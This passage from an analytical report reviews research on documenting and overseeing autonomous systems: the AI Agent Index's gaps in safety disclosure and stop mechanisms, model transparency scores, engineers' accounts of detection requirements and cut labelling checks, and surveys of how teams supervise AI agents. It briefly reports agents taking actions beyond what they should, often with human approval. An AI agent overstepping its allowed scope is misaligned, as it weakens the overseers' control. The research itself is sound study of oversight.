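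Bhat and colleagues studied the people who write model cards. They gave 16 data scientists a program and a poor model card that contradicted it in three places. Eight of them used a tool that showed the standard sections of a model card next to their code and explained what belonged in each. Three of those eight added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did.

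The tool did not help people notice errors. Participants who used it corrected 9 of their 24 contradictions, and the others corrected 10 of 24. No participant corrected all three of their contradictions. The groups were small and each task lasted only about 20 minutes, but the result suggests that a template can make a document more complete without making it more accurate.

None of these experiments measured what matters most for autonomous systems, which is whether better documents lead to fewer failures or faster repairs.

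### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits 30 widely used agents. For each agent, the researchers tried to fill in 45 fields, such as its release date, its tools and how it can be shut down. They used only public information, including documentation, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behave. A second researcher checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but they commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries.

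The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56 per cent), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 fields (8 per cent). Developers therefore publish much less about safety than about other aspects of their agents.

Some of the blanks may be harmless, because one of the eight safety fields covers known incidents, and an agent may not have had any. The index lists incidents or security concerns for eight agents, so at most 22 of the blanks can come from this field. Without that field, at least 113 of the other 210 safety fields, or 54 per cent, are still blank.

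| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop | 20 |
| Runs autonomously, with no documented way to stop | 4 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Published results on capability tests | 9 |
| System card specific to the agent | 4 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |

The four autonomous agents without a documented way to stop them are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. They may have a stop button that their manuals don't mention. Even a documented stop may be of limited use. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so people may hesitate to do either. With two of the five browser agents, users can't easily intervene from the time they send a request until the task ends.

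Staufer and colleagues' count of agent-specific system cards may be too high. They report four in most of the paper but two in one passage. Claude Code is one of the four agents credited with a card and the only agent with an entry in all eight safety fields. However, its entry for internal safety results refers to a section on misuse in the system card for the underlying model, Opus 4.5, and a test of the model may not reveal what happens once the agent has permission to delete files.

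An agent's records are often spread across several companies. HubSpot's customers set up their own Breeze agents on HubSpot's platform, which uses models from OpenAI. If such an agent sends a client the wrong price, no single company can trace the error to its source, because the customer has the instructions, HubSpot has the platform's records, and OpenAI knows how it trained the model.

People outside these companies can trace even less. ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 that signs its web requests cryptographically, so that a website can verify where they came from. Six agents identify themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with AI.

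An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems in less detail. Only 19 per cent had a public safety policy, and 9 per cent reported an external safety evaluation. Because that edition included many academic projects, comparing the two editions can't show whether developers have become more open.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition of a separate index, scores 13 companies that build the underlying models. Each company can earn up to 100 points, one for each question on which it discloses enough information. Of the questions, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted their own reports,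 and the researchers collected the information for the other six.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall overstates how much companies changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the university centre that runs the project, the researchers replaced some questions, made others stricter and added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

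Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower and two scored higher. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

That fall in participation matters because the index had previously led companies to publish more. Companies that took part in 2024 disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. This is some of the best evidence that an audit can change what developers publish, but the effect depended on their willingness to cooperate.

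People trying to trace a model's behaviour have the least information about its training data and tests. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory. Disclosure can also be incomplete when companies let anyone download their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

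A company that is transparent about its models may still document its agents poorly. IBM came first in this index by a wide margin, yet its watsonx agent platform is one of four in the AI Agent Index with no documented way to stop an agent. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored highest for transparency about models, but business agents had the largest share of blank safety fields, at 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat agents. The two indexes cover different companies, so these results don't contradict each other. Staufer and colleagues observe that business platforms treat safety mainly as data security and certification, from which readers can learn little about what an agent might do by mistake.

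### What public documents can't show

An audit of public documents can't distinguish a company that never tested its agent from one that tested it thoroughly and kept the results private. In their index of AI agents, Staufer and colleagues therefore mark a field "None found" when they find nothing, and "None" only when they can confirm that something doesn't exist. Some of the 25 agents without published safety results may have been tested.

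Trusting a document because it is complete is the opposite mistake. Most participants in Bhat and colleagues' experiment would have left the poor model card looking better but still containing at least one false statement. Both indexes mainly measure whether information is available, so a developer can score well with a detailed account of a bad test.

An auditor with access to internal records could pick robot actions at random from the event logs and check whether the company can trace each one to the right release, test result and training data. If the company can trace every action in a sample of 59, the auditor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the logged actions are traceable (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). This check would take a few days and would reveal more than a score for published documents, but it would not show whether the robot is safe.

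### Reasons for withholding information

Developers have some good reasons to keep details private. If the office agent's developer published the exact rules of its email filter, an attacker could write messages that get past it. Staufer and colleagues considered whether their list of gaps could guide attackers, and decided that the benefits outweighed the risk because the information was already public. Logs also contain other people's private messages, and the robot's recordings show children on their way to school, so a company that published them would harm people it was supposed to protect.

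Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for withholding information, though it has some merit. A competitor could save a lot of money by copying a well-chosen mixture of training data. But under the model-card proposal, a developer that can't disclose its data can instead describe how the data are distributed across groups. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose almost everything and stay in business, although IBM may have less to lose than a company whose main product is a leading model.

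Companies probably also keep their data sources secret to avoid lawsuits. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and a published list of sources could help the next claimant. Secrecy for this reason protects only the company.

These concerns don't apply to many of the blanks in the AI Agent Index. A developer can say whether users can stop an agent, whether outsiders tested it, and which version they tested without revealing any secrets. For these questions, the case for disclosure is much stronger than the case against.

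If records contain sensitive details, a company could give the full version to a regulator or an independent auditor and publish a summary. The technical documentation required by the EU AI Act already goes to authorities, not the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour such private disclosure, which can't create public trust by itself. The non-profit reviewed how 13 companies document the effects of their models after release and found uneven progress. The review drew on more than 150 papers, websites and other documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

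Private disclosure works if the authority has the time and expertise to read what it receives, and the public can't judge whether it does without seeing some of the results. The delivery company could keep its pictures and recordings private and still publish detection rates by age and weather, with the number of tests behind each rate. Parents and city officials could then see that the company had tested the robot with only two toddlers in raincoats before deploying it in the rain.

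## Interviews and surveys of engineers

An investigator would probably have to ask the engineers to find out why their team tested its robot with only two toddlers in raincoats. They might answer that nobody thought of raincoats, that more pictures cost too much, or that a manager had already announced the launch date. Since 2019, researchers have interviewed and surveyed engineers in several industries about such choices. Most samples are small, but the engineers often gave reasons that rarely appear in logs or system cards.

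### Removing functions to make a system predictable

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. One company made vehicles, one made healthcare software, and another supplied factories such as paper mills. All six considered ethics useful but said their development practices did not take it into account. They said much more about unpredictable behaviour, which worried all of them.

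The healthcare team had removed functions from its system to make it more predictable. Its development lead said the system then produced fewer unexplained results, and that the team had so far been able to explain every faulty result. A designer at the consulting company dealt with unpredictability by using the system only in confined spaces. Each team had reduced the number of situations it needed to understand, so neither had to understand its learned components any better.

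Plans for what to do after a failure were often vaguer. Some amounted to apologising and dealing with each case as it came up.

The respondents also left the main responsibility with users, such as doctors who are supposed to judge the system's suggestions critically, yet saw little reason to show them how the system works. One could defend this because a doctor mainly needs to know when the system tends to be wrong, rather than how a neural network calculates, but someone still has to tell her when it tends to be wrong. The designer at the consulting company wondered how to explain to users that the information was uncertain, and admitted to having hardly spoken to them.

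Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that regulation makes developers more aware of ethical issues. But the healthcare lead said the team thought about ethics even less because strict rules already covered so much.

### Why "detect pedestrians" is hard to specify

A car has to detect pedestrians, so engineers can't avoid writing a requirement for detection by removing the function. In *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2021) explain why this requirement is hard to write, drawing on discussions with industrial partners and a workshop, not formal interviews. Engineers usually specify a learned detector by its accuracy, so it can meet its requirement and still miss someone standing in front of the car. The accuracy figure also applies only to conditions that resemble the training data, so the choice of data partly determines where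 the system will work.

Between December 2021 and April 2022, researchers studying the Swedish car industry held seven group interviews with 19 people from three vehicle manufacturers, a supplier and a company that labels images. Two papers report on these interviews, so they count as one sample. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) covers requirements, and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) covers data and suppliers.

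One engineer said that customers typically ask for a system that should "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". To build a detector, the team has to turn this into numbers for recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its reported pedestrians that are real. Another interviewee asked whether a recall of 100 per cent would be good enough with a precision of only 50 per cent, which would mean that half of the reported pedestrians did not exist. A car that braked for all of them would violate another typical requirement, quoted in the 2021 paper, that unwanted emergency braking must not occur. The two requirements conflict, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer pedestrians.

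Some teams use several sensors and algorithms in parallel so that each component can be less reliable. If three detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same person only once in a million cases. But fog or a dark coat could easily make two of them fail together, so the true rate may be much higher.

The requirement is harder to apply to the data. Engineers told Habibullah and colleagues that they could estimate how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely someone had to draw the box around each person in a training image. The precision needed depends on how the software uses the boxes. One interviewee didn't know how to measure whether the images showed enough variety among children, not just enough children.

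Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, report uncertainty about whether a construction worker counts as a "pedestrian". If some labellers include construction workers and others don't, the detector learns from contradictory examples. An engineer in the Swedish study considered this kind of inconsistency a bigger problem than boxes that are a few pixels off, because hundreds of labellers had interpreted the same instructions differently. Consistency also came first when participants in a follow-up workshop voted on problems with labelling, but by only one vote. It received five of the 31 votes (16 per cent), and the next problems received four each.

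### Requirements that come after the tests

One of the Swedish interviewees rejected the traditional V-model for autonomous vehicles because nobody could capture the vehicles' behaviour in requirements. The interviewee's team expected to start with a few rough requirements and learn from road tests how the car should behave. Others still used the V-model for parts of the system. One described starting from a limit of one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among components. So engineers still use the V-model for brakes and computers, but mostly not for learned components.

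The operating domain can also change during development. The York method for safety cases starts by describing the operating domain, but a safety engineer in the Swedish study said the team kept adding limits to it until the remaining hazards were acceptable. If a car performs badly in snow, for example, the team can exclude snow. This is reasonable, since nobody knows in advance where a learned component will fail. But the team then needs new tests inside the final domain. It used the earlier results to set the boundary, so those results will make the system look better than it is.

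Traceability also suffers, an issue seven of the 19 interviewees raised. One said the company was aiming for full traceability throughout development. Another said that when a car performs badly, it is hard to tell which module is at fault, because each may work properly on its own and fail only when combined with others.

### Budgets, deadlines and suppliers

Saeeda and colleagues interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations in Europe between September 2024 and February 2025. They asked about the instructions companies give to people who label driving data. Several interviewees described cutting checks to save time or money. One said manual checks had fallen from 10 to 5 per cent of the labelled data.

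Suppose a labeller has overlooked a pedestrian in 20 of the 10,000 images in a batch. If reviewers check a random 10 per cent and notice every mistake they see, they have about a 12 per cent chance of finding none of the 20 (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If they check 5 per cent, the chance rises to about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The team would then be about three times as likely to conclude that the batch has no such mistakes.

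Interviewees also said that labellers skipped unusual images to meet quotas, although those are often the images a detector most needs. One person said that saving a few days of labelling had led to months of debugging. Another estimated that repairing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. Both figures are personal estimates. A manager might still cut labelling again, because the saving appears immediately and the debugging may come out of another team's budget.

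According to Saeeda and colleagues, companies typically put their labelling rules into traceable documents with numbered versions. But the head of research at one supplier said that the team could not trace which version of the labels had caused which problem, and that conflicts between versions had destroyed 15 per cent of its three-dimensional labels. The investigator of the raincoat accident could likewise be unable to trace the problem to a version of the labels, even if the robot's own log were complete.

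Another gap lies between manufacturers and their suppliers. A vehicle manufacturer traditionally sends a specification to several suppliers and chooses the cheapest offer. An engineer in the Swedish study said that this is impossible with learned components, because the two companies have to keep revising the data and the goals together. The engineer's company had chosen a supplier it could talk to instead of the cheapest one. Manufacturers press suppliers for clearer measures of data quality, but an employee of one supplier said that these were very hard to devise.

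Divided responsibility makes documentation more important and harder to get. One interviewee said that the manufacturer has to prove its own diligence and can't rely on a supplier's assurances alone. Another said that a normal supplier reveals development details only during joint reviews at the supplier's own premises, because it considers them its intellectual property. A manufacturer that needs this evidence for its safety case would therefore benefit from writing access to the data and labelling records into the contract before work begins.

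### What stops robotics teams from automating tests

Engineers can often rerun a robot test only by taking the machine outside. For *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (2020), Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners but excluded two whose work turned out not to involve robotics software. The other ten worked on products such as farm robots, cleaning robots and autonomous vehicles. Field testing was common, and some teams did it every week. The technical head of one start-up said that simulation would be the best way to test some of its software, but that the company tested in the real world instead.

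The reasons were partly technical. An automated test needs a rule for deciding whether the robot has passed, and engineers found such rules hard to write. For example, the rule may have to specify whether a robot that stops 5 centimetres from its target has failed. Several interviewees also distrusted simulators, which have their own reliability problems.

Money and deadlines mattered just as much. A manager at a start-up that makes cleaning robots said it was cheaper to pay an intern to test by hand than to build a camera system for automated tests. Two interviewees said that sponsors and clients pressed them to deliver quickly and discouraged them from spending time on tests. Four interviewees relied on intuition to test and debug. Engineers cannot rerun intuition after an update or include it in a safety case, though an experienced engineer's intuition may be very good.

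In November 2019, Afzal, Katz and colleagues surveyed robotics developers online for *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020). Of the 151 people who started the survey, 82 finished it. About 85 per cent had used simulation for testing, which seems to contradict the interviews. But people who avoid simulators had little reason to take part in a survey about them, and everyone who completed it had used one. The question also covered any past use, not just regular use.

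Far fewer had automated their tests successfully. Of the 69 people who answered that question, 27 had never tried to automate tests with a simulator, and 33 of the 42 who had tried ran into difficulties. Many simulators are designed for someone clicking on a screen. One team had to connect a physical display to its server before the simulation would run properly, and another used a program that clicked the buttons automatically. Others mentioned crashes and the cost of renting powerful graphics chips.

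These problems seem to have lasted. *Robotics Software Engineering* (2020) drew on 18 interviews and 156 survey responses and found that service robotics practitioners still considered robustness and validation their main challenges, although real-world testing was among their most common activities. Thirteen experts interviewed for *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* in 2022 considered many simulation problems unsolved. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of 247 research papers, says that autonomous systems still lag behind ordinary software in automatic testing after each software change. That review covers published research, so companies with large private simulators may be further ahead.

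### How teams build and check AI agents

Teams that build AI agents don't have to take a machine outside, but many of them also depend on people to judge the results. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results cover 86 survey responses about agents that companies were already using or piloting, in fields such as finance, technology and healthcare. Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies:

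| Practice | Share of agents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Runs fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 |
| May take minutes or longer to respond | 66% | 53 |
| People check its output | 74% | 31 |
| Another language model judges its output | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check its output | 42% | 31 |

The figure for human checking is based on 23 of 31 answers. Even if those 31 teams were a random sample, the true share could be from about 57 to 86 per cent.

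A limit of ten steps between human interventions would be very strict for some agents. Suppose the office agent handles each message in four steps: reading it, checking the calendar, looking up the rules and writing a reply. With 320 messages a day, it would need a person 128 times a day, so the head of the research group would gain little from delegating to it. The limit suits an agent that prepares one case at a time for an expert, which is what many of the interviewed teams had built.

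One such agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each stage but can't change the order. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used a structured workflow like this. Only one let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent worked in an isolated environment where automatic tests checked the results.

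The teams chose simple designs mainly because they could not otherwise make agents reliable enough. When asked about their biggest challenge, 38 per cent of respondents ranked the category that included reliability first, while only 3 per cent put governance first. Some teams gave agents read-only access to a system, so that an agent could report a fault to an engineer but not attempt a repair. Others released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less damage and someone was nearby to intervene.

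Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without training them further. Further training takes a lot of work, and a team may have to repeat it whenever the supplier releases a new model. Even for teams that skipped it, a better model could break a working agent, because they had adapted their instructions and tests to the old model's behavior. One team therefore kept old models running alongside new ones.

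### Testing agents without a benchmark

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers). They compared versions on real users, collected feedback and watched the agent in operation. They therefore did some testing after release that the formal process requires before release.

The engineers had practical reasons for this. Regulated fields had little public data, and two teams had spent months collecting and labelling their own. When every customer wanted different tools, no single set of tests would fit. Coding agents get quick feedback because a program either runs or doesn't, but a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is late or someone loses money.

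All the interviewed teams that used a language model as a judge also had people review some of the output. The judge scored its confidence in each answer, and experts reviewed those with low scores. Some teams also gave the experts a random sample of the remaining answers, without which nobody would find the cases where the judge was confident but wrong.

Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle. I would not rely on that prediction, because the teams' reasons for involving people were largely temporary. Agents made mistakes, and good tests were scarce. Models have improved a lot since 2025, and in Anthropic's data on Claude Code, people were already letting agents work for longer by January 2026. The step limits have probably loosened as well.

 

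### Who designs the oversight

The EU AI Act will require providers to design human oversight into high-risk systems. Coding agents mostly fall outside this requirement, and their users design much of the oversight themselves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work. The developers began overseeing an agent before it started work, by restricting what it could do and agreeing on a plan with it. They then watched it work and reviewed the result.

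The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Agent-written code was difficult to review, so some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves time, but code that passes its tests can still be wrong, especially if the same agent wrote both.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use coding agents, found that agents' autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. It recommends that teams agree on permissions together. Most of the developers also found supervising agents demanding, even when their workload fell, so the study advises managers to set aside time for it. If managers count only the hours an agent saves, developers have to fit supervision around their other work.

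Human approval alone does little to prevent agents from overstepping. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites research in which people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what an agent should have done.

In other organisations, it can be unclear whose job oversight is. Industry interviewees in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) worried that too few people were checking AI systems. One said that companies direct data scientists to concentrate on mathematics and algorithms, leaving a gap in their knowledge of data. European privacy law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, and another interviewee asked why the AI Act did not require an equivalent.

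Future overseers can also help design a system before it is finished. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), they built paper prototypes of the screens they would want to use. One of their four main needs was a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. A team could meet that need with little effort while the design is still on paper, but after release it might have to change the software, staffing and contracts to do so.

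### Who takes part in these studies

Interviews help researchers discover engineers' reasons but are a poor way to measure how common those reasons are. Saeeda and colleagues heard no new themes in their last three interviews, which suggests they had covered the main concerns of people like their participants, but this doesn't show what share of companies halve their checks.

Engineers also have reasons to describe their work favourably, especially when a colleague is in the same group interview, so their admissions are more convincing than their assurances. An engineer gains little by falsely saying that the team cut its checks, but one who says that the team documents everything may be describing company policy rather than what the team does. Afzal and colleagues sent their interview findings to the participants, and four of the six who replied agreed completely. This makes it less likely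 that the researchers misunderstood the participants, but the participants could still have described their work too favourably.

Confidentiality limits both who takes part and what they reveal. Of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied, 12 worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, partly because people elsewhere feared breaking confidentiality agreements. The Swedish engineers would not disclose their numerical targets for detecting pedestrians.

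Pan and colleagues based their main results only on agents that had reached users or a pilot. Research prototypes ran for many more steps, which may mean that teams restrict agents before release or that the more ambitious projects are never released. The survey had no comparable group of failed projects, so it can't show that simple designs caused the others to succeed.

Military teams hardly appear in this research. Twelve of the 82 people in the simulator survey had worked on robotics in government, but that work may not have involved weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing, and retesting after changes, but there are no comparable interviews with weapons engineers to show whether they face the same pressure to cut back on checks as the people who label pictures of pedestrians.
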